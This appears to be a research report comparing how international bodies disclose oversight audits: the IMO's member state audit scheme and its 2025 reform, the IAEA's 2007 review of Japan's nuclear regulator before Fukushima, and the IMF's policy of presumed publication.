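Resolution A.1067(28) gave a state up to three years after its audit to complete its corrective action. For states audited in 2016, that period ended during 2019. The IMO's September 2019 report does not give the number of findings closed or still open. According to the report, some states had passed their own deadlines without sending all the required comments on their progress, and it includes a request that the Assembly remind them.

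The IMO posted 49 corrective action plans but only 25 sets of comments, so for at least 24 plans other governments had no account of progress to read. Some of those accounts were not yet due. The IMO posted comments as it received them, so readers had only each state's word that it had fixed the problems.

In 2019 the IMO began follow-up audits of the states it had audited in 2016. It started with documents and planned to begin any necessary visits in 2020. The secretariat would therefore have known more than it reported. ICAO, by contrast, publishes how many findings it closes in a year, although its figures have weaknesses.

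Confidentiality did not guarantee cooperation with the audit. Eritrea asked to postpone its audit, due in January 2019, without giving the exceptional reasons that the rules require. Two years later, the IMO was still waiting for a reply, according to its schedule.

States that were audited twice could provide better evidence on reform. If Liberia or Panama received a confidential report in the voluntary years and another after 2022, comparing the two would show which faults it had fixed while no outsider could press it to do so. The manual told auditors to review documents from any previous IMO audit, so some of them have presumably made this comparison. But the rules required the secretariat to keep audit records only until later material replaced them, so the earlier reports may no longer exist.

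### How anonymous the summaries were

The consolidated summaries were meant to spread lessons while protecting the states. The protection was incomplete because the IMO also published its audit schedule, which lists the 19 states it audited in 2016. The first summary covers 18 of them, and all 18 had findings on reporting, so at most one of the 19 had no such finding. At most two had no finding on legislation.

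The secretariat wrote that it had audited four of the 18 only on general and flag state duties because of their location. The four states on the list with no sea coast are Hungary, Mongolia, Paraguay and Serbia, so the findings on coasts and ports must belong to the others.

This is not enough to identify which country lacked a search and rescue plan, so even serious details stayed anonymous. But the anonymity also put good administrations at a disadvantage, because outsiders could not tell a state on the 2016 list with only a few minor findings from one with thirty. ICAO's William Voss had likewise complained that confidential aviation audits hid the countries that had done well.

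### Was the secrecy worth it?

The best argument for confidentiality in the early years was that the audits were voluntary. About 69 states took part, including the big open registries, and some might have stayed away if they had expected the shipping press to report their faults. A confidential audit that leads to some improvements is better than no audit. But more than half of the IMO's members did not volunteer even though the results would be confidential, so fear of publicity was not the only obstacle.

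This argument lost most of its force in January 2016, when states could no longer lawfully refuse an audit. The IMO nevertheless kept the reports confidential for almost another ten years, until it replaced the rules in December 2025. Confidentiality may have been necessary to get compulsory audits approved, since the governments that had to agree to them would be audited themselves. After 2016, though, the case for confidentiality rested on candour and sovereignty, and there is little evidence that it made states more candid.

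One argument against secrecy is that nobody outside the governments could press an administration to fix the problems auditors had found. Seafarers, insurers, port workers and people living on polluted coasts all have an interest in whether an administration does its job, but they could learn the findings only if the state chose to disclose them. Other governments knew more but had reason not to complain, since a state that criticized another's lax oversight could expect equally close scrutiny of its own report.

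Transparency International's 2018 paper criticized the IMO's secrecy more generally but did not discuss the audits. It objected that the public could not find out what national delegates argued for, that journalists could not name speakers in open sessions without their consent, and that the IMO had no policy on public access to information. It recommended a policy with "limited and clearly defined exceptions". Applied to audits, this would have reversed the 2013 rules, under which a state could refuse release without giving a reason. The IMO would have had to justify withholding a report.

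The same paper described how much the IMO depends on the states it audits. Ten countries provided 64 per cent of members' contributions in 2016, with Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands contributing the most. Four of the five big open registries also had seats on the IMO's Council, which oversees the audit scheme and decides requests to postpone audits. Transparency International argued that the IMO had no way to assure the public that these states had not bought influence, though it did not claim that any had. Publishing the audits would have been one way to do so, since outsiders could then have checked whether the auditors treated Panama as strictly as Papua New Guinea.

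### Port inspection lists

The secrecy was never complete, because port inspectors were already publishing evidence about flag states. Under the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding, European maritime authorities and Canada coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. When inspectors find a serious fault, they detain the ship until its owner repairs it. Every year during the IMO scheme, the Paris authorities used these detentions to sort flags into white, grey and black lists. Asian and Pacific authorities published a similar list under the Tokyo Memorandum, and the United States Coast Guard published its own figures.

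The Paris lists used three years of inspections and left out flags with fewer than 30. They took a detention rate of 7 per cent as the norm and allowed a margin for chance. A flag with 100 inspections, for example, went on the black list with 12 or more detentions and on the white list with two or fewer.

Black-listed flags lost business as a result. Inspectors selected their ships for inspection more often, and could ban a ship from the region's ports after repeated detentions. An owner facing such delays could switch to a white-listed flag, so the lists threatened the registration fees that many flag states depended on. A flag state that hired more surveyors after 2016 may have been responding to the IMO's auditors, to the lists or to both.

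The lists also weaken the commercial argument for keeping the audits secret. A registry that wanted to discredit a competitor could already cite the competitor's place on the black list. An audit report would have added the reasons for that place, such as untrained surveyors or unsupervised classification societies. Those details would also have helped anyone who wanted the state to fix the problems.

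But detentions show only the condition of ships that call at foreign ports. They cannot show whether a flag state investigates accidents impartially, or whether a flag is white-listed because of careful shipowners rather than the work of its own officials. They also miss much of what the auditors examined. In the first 18 audits, more than half of the findings and observations were outside the section on flag state duties, and lists of detained ships do not record faults such as missing search and rescue exercises or inadequate facilities for ships' waste.

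## The IMO's 2025 decision to share reports with members and show implementation to the public

On 3 December 2025 the IMO's Assembly adopted Resolution A.1211(34), which gives every member government access to a state's full audit report whether or not that state agrees. The public will see a chart of how far each audited state carries out its duties, but can read the report only if the state consents. The new rules replaced those of 2013 on 30 June 2026, and the IMO plans to start its second cycle of audits in July 2027.

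### The old and new rules on disclosure

Both resolutions deal with disclosure in paragraph 6.3, which has five clauses in the version the IMO adopted in 2013 and eight in the 2025 version.

| Subject | 2013 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Planning of the audit | Open, through a memorandum with the state | Same |
| Interim report and audit records | Confidential, unless the state authorizes release | Confidential |
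| Final report | Confidential, unless the state authorizes release | All member states receive it |
| Wording of the executive summary | Standard format, which the state must accept | Same |
| Release of the executive summary | Only with consent given before the audit | All member states receive it |
| Corrective action plan, progress report and follow-up report | The state may disclose its own actions | All member states receive them |
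| Release of these five documents to the public | Only with the state's consent | Only with consent given before the audit |
| Chart of the state's level of implementation | None | Public |
| Anonymous digest of several audits | Periodic | Periodic, with best practices added |
| Status reports on each state's repairs | None | Periodic, for an IMO body to consider |

Other governments mainly gain access to the final report, which states had seldom shared before, and the follow-up report, which records which corrections the auditors accepted for each finding. The follow-up report may take three or four years from the audit to appear, and until then readers will still have only the state's own account of what it has corrected.

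The wording leaves a reluctant state some room to resist. Most of the clauses use "should", and the resolution still contains an old sentence under which only the audited state may authorize the release of reports. In the model memorandum that each state signs before its audit, however, the state agrees that all members will receive the five documents. But the memorandum creates no legal obligations, and the state can modify or cancel it with a month's notice. The resolution does not specify what would happen if a government modified or canceled it after reading an unfavorable interim report.

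The new text is weaker on public release in one respect, because it no longer makes states responsible for authorizing release. A state need only consider authorizing release to the public.

The clause on status reports, however, may make more information public than the rest of the paragraph suggests. The Council will review these reports, which cover individual states. According to IMO's *Council, 132nd session (C 132), 8-12 July 2024* (2024), the Council has decided that documents the secretariat submits to it become public before each meeting unless the Council decides otherwise. A list of states that had not carried out their plans could therefore become public, even though the public cannot read a state's progress report without that state's consent. The Council may well decide to withhold the list.

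### What stays confidential

The interim report and the auditors' notes and records remain with the audited state, the audit team and the Secretary-General. The list of documents for release also leaves out the team leader's mission report, so other governments will not see its account of how the audit went and any difficulties the team met, such as evasive officials.

A state can also ask the IMO to remove sensitive or classified information from the final report and the follow-up report before other governments receive them. This would protect details such as a coastguard's patrol routes. But the resolution does not define "sensitive", name anyone to judge the request or require the IMO to mark what it has removed. A state could therefore use the rule to cut an embarrassing passage, possibly without readers ever knowing.

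The public has a right only to the chart. A booklet on the new system, IMO's *IMSAS Continuous Monitoring Mechanism (ICMM)* (2026), includes a sample that scores a state on nine components:

| Component | Score in the sample |
|---|---|
| Accident investigation | 86% |
| Enforcement arrangements | 81% |
| Jurisdiction | 73% |
| Control, survey and inspection | 72% |
| Legislation, rules and regulations | 56% |
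| Organization and authority | 55% |
| Delegation to recognized organizations | 43% |
| Reporting requirements | 33% |
| Promulgation of rules | 20% |
| Overall | 58% |

The overall figure matches the simple average of the nine components, so they appear to be weighted equally. If so, the state could gain almost nine points by raising promulgation (making the rules known to those who must follow them) from 20 to 100 per cent, without improving its poor handling of the private surveyors.

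According to the resolution's sequence of activities, the chart becomes public before the state submits its corrective action plan. The resolution does not specify whether the chart changes when auditors later verify a repair. This matters for reform because, in the earlier illustration, publicity led to repairs only when a verified repair cleared the public record. A state can improve its public record within about four years if the IMO updates the chart after the follow-up, but if the IMO waits for the next audit, the chart could show a fault for up to nine years, even if the state fixed it in the first year.

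### Why members changed course

The IMO gives states' failure to fix enough shortcomings as a main reason for the revision. Some states made notable progress after their first compulsory audits, but the number of shortcomings closed "remained limited", and some states did not report progress on every finding. The scheme also had no structured way to deal with governments that neglected the follow-up. France had made a similar argument at ICAO in 2004.

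The IMO's account is good evidence that confidential audits had not produced enough reform, since an organization has little reason to exaggerate the failings of its own scheme. However, it does not show that confidentiality was the cause. The booklet also mentions shortages of qualified staff, poor coordination between ministries and a lack of understanding of the rules, which disclosure will not directly fix. It does not give the number or share of shortcomings that states had corrected.

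Members took more than six years to agree on the revision. In July 2019 the Council considered a proposal for continuous monitoring and endorsed the general approach "in principle", according to InterManager's *IMO Council 122nd session* (2019), a summary by the ship managers' trade association. The Council wanted detailed papers for its 124th session, but the pandemic disrupted the work. In December 2022 the Council returned to the proposal and agreed to revive a joint working group, which met in October 2023, October 2024 and March 2025. IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025) records that the Council approved the text that went to the Assembly.

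Meanwhile, the Council kept asking states to publish their reports voluntarily. It asked in July 2024, when the IMO had carried out 129 compulsory audits. IMO's *Council, 133rd session (C 133), 18-22 November 2024* (2024) reports that it asked again that November, when the total was 132. It asked again in July 2025, at the session that approved the new rules. The repeated requests suggest that few states had responded. The Council was also becoming more open about its own work, and decided in July 2024 to stream its plenary meetings live.

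The Council's public summaries do not mention any opposition to the new disclosure rules. That is weak evidence of agreement, because the summaries record decisions rather than debates, and the Council excluded working groups from live streaming. Some provisions, such as the need for consent to public release and the right to have sensitive passages removed, look like concessions to governments that wanted less disclosure, but the summaries do not show who asked for them.

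The booklet says the 2019 proposal drew on similar programmes at "other United Nations agencies", but it does not name ICAO. ICAO is the most likely source, since it was already using continuous monitoring, a percentage for "effective implementation" and a public chart for each state.

### Continuous monitoring

The new audit cycle can last nine years instead of seven, but states must keep information about their maritime administration up to date on a web platform. The IMO calls this the IMSAS Continuous Monitoring Mechanism. Auditors use the information to decide how much of the administration to examine on site.

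The IMO has divided its members into five groups according to when their first compulsory audits took place, and it visits each group in turn. Within a group, it starts with the states that had the most shortcomings still open after the follow-up.

Readers can already use this rule to learn something about named states, although the reports behind the ranking may still be confidential. The schedule in the IMO booklet ranks the 40 states in the first group, with Côte d'Ivoire eleventh and Azerbaijan last, so Côte d'Ivoire probably had at least as many open shortcomings as Azerbaijan. This inference does not work for Iran and Israel, which IMO records show are third and fourth because the Council postponed their earlier audits. The schedule also omits the number of shortcomings, so readers cannot tell a large gap between two states from a small one.

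### The lighter visit

About six months before an audit, the team calculates three indicators from what the state has supplied. If they average 70 per cent or more, the state qualifies for a limited on-site audit, in which the team may leave out some areas. Otherwise it gets a full one. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Indicator | What the state supplies | What the percentage measures | Example |
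|---|---|---|---|
| Gap analysis | The national law and the responsible body for each treaty obligation | Obligations that appear to be met, out of all that apply | 90% |
| Verification index | Evidence of repairs since the last audit | Findings and observations with completed corrective action, out of all those with a plan | 50% |
| State audit questionnaire | An account of its organization, laws and procedures | Answers that indicate compliance, out of all applicable questions | 85% |
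| Average | | | 75% |

The state qualifies with half its findings still open. Because the rule uses a simple average, high scores for laws and the questionnaire can offset uncorrected findings. With the same scores on those two measures, the state would qualify after correcting only 35 per cent of its findings. With perfect scores on both, it would need to correct only 10 per cent.

The resolution limits the damage by restricting what auditors may skip. They must always examine the "common areas" of the audit standard, such as strategy, legislation and record-keeping. They may skip a section on flag, coastal or port duties only if it has no open findings or observations and both the gap analysis and the questionnaire answers, once the team has verified them, indicate compliance.

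Suppose the state in the example had 20 findings, and the ten still open concern its supervision of recognized organizations and its accident investigations. The auditors must look at both subjects again, but they could skip the coastal sections, which include search and rescue, if the documents for those sections looked satisfactory. If the ten open findings were spread across every section, the "limited" audit would cover as many sections as a full one.

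This safeguard works well for known faults, but not for a fault that appeared after the last audit or that the previous team missed. For example, an administration may have stopped checking its surveyors while its manual still requires the checks. Unless the documents show this, the auditors have no reason to include the subject. If a state was first audited in 2016 and is visited again in 2027, a section skipped on the second visit might not be examined until the third cycle, more than 20 years after the IMO last examined it.

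If auditors find signs of trouble during a limited visit, under the IMO resolution the team leader still needs the state's agreement to widen the audit. A state with something to hide could therefore keep the auditors to the areas that its own paperwork had helped to choose. The booklet mentions that auditors may widen the audit but omits this condition.

### Self-reported data and candour

The auditors check a state's questionnaire answers by reading the laws and other evidence, asking for clarification and comparing the answers with the IMO's shipping database. These checks should catch a false claim that a law exists, but are much less likely to catch one about daily practice. The IMO calls the review of the questionnaire a preliminary assessment, not a document-based audit.

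The system gives officials a reason to present their work favourably, because an admitted gap lowers the score and brings auditors to the area concerned. The resolution sets no penalty for an inaccurate answer. In the earlier illustration, an official disclosed a weakness only if the auditors had more than about a 44 per cent chance of finding it anyway. Suppose a full audit has a 60 per cent chance of finding the weakness, but a clean answer on the questionnaire makes the auditors half as likely to look, which reduces the chance to 30 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, the official discloses the weakness under the old system and conceals it under the new one.

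Self-reporting can also help honest officials. A state that admits a problem early can ask for technical help before the auditors arrive, and the auditors can use its frank answers to focus where they are most useful. Some governments will value these benefits more than a shorter visit. The risk is greatest in administrations where senior officials care mainly about the score and junior staff fill in the forms.

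The final report will include the state's questionnaire as it stood when the audit began, and every member government will receive the report, which could discourage exaggeration. Other governments, including the state's rivals and partners, will be able to see whether it often claims compliance where auditors find faults. ICAO could make the same comparison with its own compliance checklists to test officials' candour. However, governments cannot make this comparison for the sections that auditors skipped, which are the ones where the state's answers were most favourable.

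### Compared with ICAO's arrangement of 2006 to 2008

The IMO's new arrangement resembles the one ICAO had reached by 2008, in which governments receive full reports and the public sees a chart. The two organizations developed their arrangements differently, and some of the details differ.

| | ICAO by 2008 | IMO under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to the chart | Sought from each state, with a deadline and a public list of refusers | Built into the model memorandum for every state |
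| Content of the chart | Eight elements, scored from 1 to 10, beside the world average | Nine components and an overall score, as percentages |
| Full report to the public | The state's choice, which it could make after the audit | The state's choice before the audit |
| Time to improve before first publication | Up to two years from the 2006 conference | About 19 months from adoption to the first audit |
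| Warning of imminent danger | All governments, if the state does not act in time | No such procedure |

The IMO has handled consent better than ICAO did, because it won't have to persuade or embarrass states one at a time, and no government can choose between an old result and a new one. The IMO's overall percentage will also make states easier to rank than ICAO's first charts did. That may encourage reform, but it also gives governments more reason to pursue the changes that raise their scores most easily.

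The IMO's rules do not provide for an urgent warning, which is a serious omission. If auditors found that a flag state was certifying ships nobody had surveyed, the interim report containing that finding would be confidential. Other governments would have to wait for the executive summary, which the audited state must accept before it is released. They could inspect the ships in port in the meantime, but they would have no alert from the IMO prompting them to do so.

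### What has taken effect so far

By October 2026 the new rules were in force, but the IMO had not begun any second-cycle audits under them. It had published the schedule and the booklet and started preparing its auditors. Shipping Australia's *IMO prepares for second cycle of IMO Member State Audit Scheme* (2026) reports that on 3 February, 125 auditors from 66 states attended an online briefing about the new framework and changes to the auditors' manual. The resolution does not open final reports from the first cycle, so other governments still need consent to read them.

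Somalia, Iran and Kiribati are first on the schedule with confirmed dates, all in July 2027. The auditors should calculate those states' indicators around January 2027 and tell them about three months later whether they qualify for a limited visit. Until then, nobody can say how many states will reach 70 per cent, or how often auditors will disagree with a state's answers.

The states with the most ships come much later. The IMO has placed the Marshall Islands in the group for July 2031 to June 2033; the Bahamas, Liberia and Malta in the one for July 2033 to June 2035; and Panama in the last group, which runs to December 2036. These are the five big open registries, so the public may wait up to ten years for a chart of some of the administrations that matter most.

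Evidence on reform will take longer to appear than evidence on scores. Given the time states have to correct problems, the first follow-up reports will probably appear in 2030 or 2031. The most useful comparison would then be between the share of findings a state closed after its confidential first audit and the share it closed after its second. This would require the IMO to publish the earlier figures. Even then, a higher share after the second audit would not prove that publication had worked, because continuous monitoring and the Council's review of corrections began under the same resolution.

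## International reviews of nuclear regulators, and Japan's review before Fukushima

ICAO and the IMO can require an audit, but they need the state's consent to publish the full report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews a national nuclear regulator only when the government invites it, but then publishes the full report unless the government objects.

The IAEA has reviewed national nuclear regulators since 2006 through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). In June 2007 an IRRS team visited Japan and judged its nuclear regulator to be effectively independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to a severe accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and Japan replaced the regulator the following year. Because the 2007 report is public, anyone can check what the reviewers noticed, how plainly they reported it and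 what Japan did about it.

### From invitation to publication

A government usually asks for a review two to three years ahead. Its regulator then spends months comparing its own work with the IAEA's safety standards and drafts a plan to fix the weaknesses it finds. According to *IRRS home*, the IAEA's web page for the service, 12 to 21 experts then visit for 9 to 15 days. Most are regulators from other countries, whom the IAEA chooses in consultation with the host. They read documents, interview officials and visit regulated sites.

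The team makes a recommendation where the country falls short of an IAEA safety requirement, and a suggestion where an improvement would help but is not required. It also records good practices for other countries to copy. The host country decides whether to act on the recommendations and suggestions.

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) set out how a report reaches the public:

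1. During the visit, the reviewers show their draft recommendations to the officials concerned and hear their comments.
2. The team settles its recommendations before it leaves. After that, the host may correct only factual and editorial errors.
3. The IAEA issues a press release based on the executive summary as soon as the visit ends, and aims to finish the full report within two months of receiving the host's corrections.
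4. For 90 days, only the host, the team and the IAEA staff concerned may read the report, unless the host decides to release it.
5. The IAEA then publishes the report, unless the host has specifically asked it not to.

The host therefore reads the report before deciding whether to make it public, whereas the IMO's members have to decide before the audit. But the IAEA publishes the report unless the host government asks it not to.

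Ministers, rather than the regulator, may decide whether to publish. When a review team left Britain in October 2019, the government planned to publish the report in February or March, subject to ministerial agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019). The IAEA uses a similar rule for its reviews of individual power plants. Its *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2015), a plant review on the website of TEPCO, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, still has its "restricted" cover sheet, with an instruction to remove it only after the 90-day restriction has ended.

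The IAEA counts 149 missions from 2006 to 2024 on its page for the service but gives no total for published reports. Its public calendar of missions has reports to download for follow-up reviews in Greece, Lithuania and Romania, and for a review of the IAEA itself, but these are too few to estimate the share of missions with published reports. The calendar also lists missions that have no report to download, so anyone can see that a report is missing. That gives a government some reason not to object to publication.

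### What the reviewers wrote in 2007

Japan invited the IAEA to review the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the country's nuclear power plants. Ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, André-Claude Lacoste, visited for six days. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), issued that December, makes nine recommendations and 17 suggestions and lists 15 good practices in its first seven chapters, which cover topics from legislation to safety guides.

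NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also set energy policy and promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's standards required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any body that promoted nuclear technology. The team concluded that NISA met this requirement, and noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promoting nuclear power. It suggested only that legislation could reflect NISA's independence "more clearly in future".

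Other facts in the report, however, give reason to doubt NISA's independence. The minister signed the reactor licences. Some of NISA's staff were career ministry officials, who were expected to stay for at least three years but could also rotate through the ministry's other departments. An official who had been strict with a power company might therefore later work with colleagues who promoted nuclear power. The team criticized this rotation because it deprived NISA of expertise, but did not connect it with independence.

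The team often described a weakness more firmly than it asked for a remedy:

| What the team described | What it asked for | Among the summary's priorities? |
|---|---|---|
| NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Suggestion: make its independence clearer in law | No |
| The duties of NISA and other nuclear bodies "seem intertwined" | Recommendation: clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which supervised it | Yes |
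| Inspectors could carry out inspections only at times set by law | Recommendation: give them authority to inspect at any time | No |
| NISA had no clear basis for closing a plant over poor performance unless equipment was at fault | Recommendation: clarify its authority | No |
| No law covered accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand | Suggestion: "continue to develop" a systematic approach to them | No |

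The executive summary is more favourable than the chapters. Its three major findings are that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework, that NISA played a major role in developing it, and that work to improve NISA's relations with industry and others had begun. Its five priorities leave out inspectors' access and severe accidents, so anyone who read only the summary would have missed both issues. A minister could also have quoted the verdict on independence word for word to reassure the public.

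### What Japan did about it

The recommendation on access concerned legal limits on inspectors' work. Inspectors could enter a plant whenever they wanted, but they could carry out inspections, interview staff and request certain information only during periods fixed by law. Outside those periods they sometimes relied on what the team called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the company. Claims Journal (2016) reported that in January 2016 Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who had helped a new IAEA team, said the 2007 mission had raised the issue but Japan had never acted on it.

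The suggestion on severe accidents addressed a weakness that became more important in 2011. The team explained that Japan had no legal rules on such accidents because it considered preventive measures enough to keep its plants safe. NISA had strongly urged companies to prepare for severe accidents, but preparation was voluntary.

In 2015 the IAEA published a report on the Fukushima accident. According to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, the report found that a major factor was the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". Plant operators accepted the assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* (2015) gives a similar account.

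The 2007 team therefore recorded a version of the belief the IAEA later blamed, without challenging it. It treated the lack of legal rules as something for NISA to keep working on, even though companies could lawfully leave the preparations undone.

Firmer wording might not have prevented the accident, since Japan did not act on the recommendation about inspectors, which was firmly worded. None of the recommendations or suggestions in the first seven chapters mentions tsunamis, because the team was reviewing a regulator and not the defences of a particular site. A rule requiring companies to prepare for accidents beyond the design limits could still have helped, whatever the cause, if NISA had enforced it.

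The timing of follow-up missions was another weakness. The current guidelines recommend a follow-up mission two to four years after the first visit, which for Japan would have been between June 2009 and June 2011. Even on that schedule, the accident could have happened before anyone checked what Japan had done.

### Why the report was mild

If the reviewers expected the public to read their report, that would explain the mild summary, which most readers would see first, better than it explains the chapters. The chapters contain several statements that would have embarrassed Japan, and reviewers who feared publicity would probably have cut those first. The team wrote that companies had in some cases planned cover-ups of past events, and that NISA seemed to "direct and overrule" companies instead of listening to them.

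The IAEA described the service as a way for regulators to learn from one another, "neither an inspection nor an audit." Japan invited the reviewers and chose what they would examine, limiting the review to power plants and leaving out radiation protection.

The later guidelines contain two rules that can soften a report, whether or not it is published. The team leader should make sure that recommendations to a government are "realistically achievable", and that the summary credits the host for weaknesses it had already found and planned to fix. In 2007 a team might well have thought it unrealistic to ask Japan to separate NISA from the ministry, although Japan created a new regulator within two years of the accident.

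The reviewers were also colleagues of the people they reviewed. Lacoste, who led the team to Japan in 2007, headed the regulator in France, which had hosted the first full-scope review the year before. The reviewers therefore had the same reason to be considerate as the officials who carry out IMO audits.

The team may also have believed what it wrote. It had six days, relied heavily on NISA's self-assessment and documents, and accompanied NISA's inspectors on one plant inspection. Under the IAEA's standard, the team had to judge whether the regulator was independent in effect, which is hard for visitors to do when no recent dispute has tested that independence. If ministry officials had quietly discouraged NISA from being strict, the team might not have learned of it from its interviews.

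The reviewers' position as guests and colleagues explains the mild wording better than publicity does, but the report alone is not enough to settle the question. Comparing the team's early drafts with the published text would help show whether the team softened its criticism after the Japanese officials commented.

### The return visits of 2016 and 2020

Japan invited the IAEA back after setting up the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012. The 2016 visit lasted 12 days and also covered research reactors, radioactive waste and emergency planning, among other subjects, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). Philippe Jamet, who had given the IAEA's closing remarks at the end of the 2007 mission, led the team, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*.

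In its press release, the IAEA (2016) said that the new regulator had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence as nuclear facilities prepared to restart. Jamet was blunter at a news conference, where he called the inspection rules "very complex and very rigid" and said that inspectors should be able to go where they wanted at any plant at any time. Shunichi Tanaka, who chaired the regulator, acknowledged the shortcomings. The NRA (2016) received the full report on 23 April, three months after the visit, and posted it on its website.

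The reviewers were also guests in 2016, and Jamet was speaking directly to reporters, so neither condition forces a reviewer to be mild. But after the accident the host was a new regulator, which had little reason to defend NISA's rules and could use criticism from abroad to help get them changed.

Japan acted sooner this time than it had before Fukushima. World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* reports that a follow-up team in January 2020 found that the country had strengthened its inspections. The team also recommended further measures on workers' radiation exposure and the transport of radioactive material.

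Publication alone therefore did not produce reform. The IAEA raised the issue of inspectors' access in two public reports, and Japan acted only after the second, by which time it had been through the Fukushima disaster and had a new regulator that wanted the change. Publicity probably did NISA little harm because the 2007 summary was favourable. The reports also gave no score for comparing countries, and the IAEA warned readers not to compare the number of recommendations in each. That warning is sensible because the reviews vary in scope, but it removes one source of pressure.

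Publication did help people hold Japan to account afterwards. Anyone can look up the 2007 recommendation, confirm Shima's complaint, and see how the IAEA's reviewers misjudged the risk. A public score for NISA would have preserved much less of this evidence.

### How many recommendations states carry out

Unlike ICAO and the IMO, the IAEA has published the share of reviewers' advice that states had dealt with by the follow-up visit. For follow-up missions from 2018 to 2022, it reports that states had closed just under 85 per cent of 669 recommendations and suggestions, leaving a little over 100 open. The share closed ranged from 50 per cent in one country to 98 per cent in another.

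These favorable results cover only countries that asked for a follow-up. A government that has done little can put off asking, or never ask, which keeps its unfinished work out of the total. Suggestions also count the same as recommendations, so the figure does not show whether states closed the most important items.

Many of the items that stayed open needed action from a government or parliament, such as new nuclear laws, enough money and staff for the regulator, and coordination between authorities. Regulators cannot pass laws or set their own budgets, so publicity that embarrasses them may achieve little unless it also reaches ministers.

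The figure is higher for reviews of power plants. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports that operators had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, over 95 per cent of issues by a follow-up visit, usually 18 months later. This standard is easier to meet because it includes work still in progress. Plant managers can also change many of their own procedures without waiting for legislation.

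Neither figure shows whether publication made a difference. The IAEA could learn more by comparing countries that released their reports with any that kept them restricted, although a government that asks for secrecy may also intend to do less.

Independence has remained a problem for some regulators. The IAEA told its members in 2025 that mission reports included recommendations on independence. Invited reviewers therefore sometimes criticize a regulator's position in government, although the 2007 team made only a suggestion.

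### Security missions

Through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service, the IAEA also sends teams to examine how a country protects nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. These visits are voluntary too, but the public generally sees much less of the results because a report could help an attacker. ICAO restricts its security audits for the same reason.

In the calendar of missions, the IAEA offers reports on its review of Denmark's nuclear regulator and its follow-up review of Armenia's, but none on its physical protection missions to Finland, Hungary and the United States.

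The United States does publish some reviews. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the report of a 2010 regulatory review on its website. The report contained two recommendations, 20 suggestions and 25 good practices, and even covered the relationship between safety and security. Hungary's review of emergency preparedness is also available to download. Whether a report is published therefore seems to depend more on the subject of the mission than on the openness of the country.

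The IAEA publicly lists where its security teams have been. Its *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar*, for example, includes a follow-up physical protection mission to Japan in November 2018. Unlike ICAO's security validation missions, IAEA missions follow an invitation, so a listing reveals little about a country's weaknesses.

The information the public does get is usually favourable. The European Nuclear Society's *Successfully Concluded Three IAEA Missions to Europe* reports that, after a security mission to Switzerland, the IAEA announced that the country had a strong nuclear security regime and was committed to improving it. Such a press release protects sensitive details, but readers cannot check the praise against the findings. Readers of the Japanese safety review could compare its reassuring summary with the chapters and see what the summary left out.

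### Confidential debates between governments

Governments also review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty on the safety of civil nuclear power plants. Each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, and the other parties question it at a review meeting. A state can publish its own report, as Japan has done, but Article 27 makes the content of the debates confidential. It also protects information that a state may lawfully withhold, for example on national security or the physical protection of nuclear material.

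Officials may speak more frankly about other governments, as well as their own, when debates are closed. They also have the written reports, so they can press a country on a vague passage. But the public cannot tell whether anyone asked a hard question, and a government can ignore a clear warning without voters finding out.

Japan took part in the confidential debates at these meetings before 2011 and also had a review with a public report, but neither led it to require preparation for severe accidents before Fukushima. Other governments may have challenged Japan's assumptions more firmly than the 2007 team did, but Article 27 prevents the public from finding out.

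## Publication and candour in International Monetary Fund assessments

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to its member states and advises them on their economies. Its staff write a full report on each country for the Executive Board, whose directors represent the members, and the IMF usually publishes the report with a few passages removed. It counts these removals and has surveyed officials and its own staff about candour.

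In an Article IV consultation, IMF staff discuss a country's economic policies with its finance ministry and central bank, then report to the Board. In the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), experts examine a country's financial system, including how well the authorities supervise banks. The FSAP is closer to an oversight audit because part of it is an assessment of the national supervisor against international standards. However, most of the IMF's figures on candour come from its economic reports.

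### From secrecy to presumed publication

The IMF began publishing country reports in the 1990s. In 2003 its Board considered making publication of Article IV reports compulsory but decided against it, according to the news article *IMF Decides Against Mandatory Disclosure of Article IV Reports* (2003). IMF staff had pointed to a treaty clause that requires a 70 per cent vote to release Board documents. Others replied that the clause did not cover reports written by staff, and the Board left the question open.

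The IMF now calls publication "voluntary but presumed". The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Staff send their report to the Board without first showing the government a draft. They may show it only certain parts, such as the passages that describe its own views.
2. Before the Board finishes discussing the report, the government may object to publication, ask for more time or ask for deletions. If it does none of these, the IMF publishes.
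3. If the government asked for time or deletions, the IMF assumes consent after 14 days, unless the government objects or asks for more time. The limit is 28 days.
4. If the government objects, the IMF posts a notice on the country's web page, which stays there until the report appears.

A state can opt out of the rule that treats silence as consent to publication, and 27 members had done so by 2024. The IMF still posts a notice if a state that has opted out misses its deadline. The IMF routinely names states that refuse publication, report by report, whereas ICAO did so once, after a two-year campaign.

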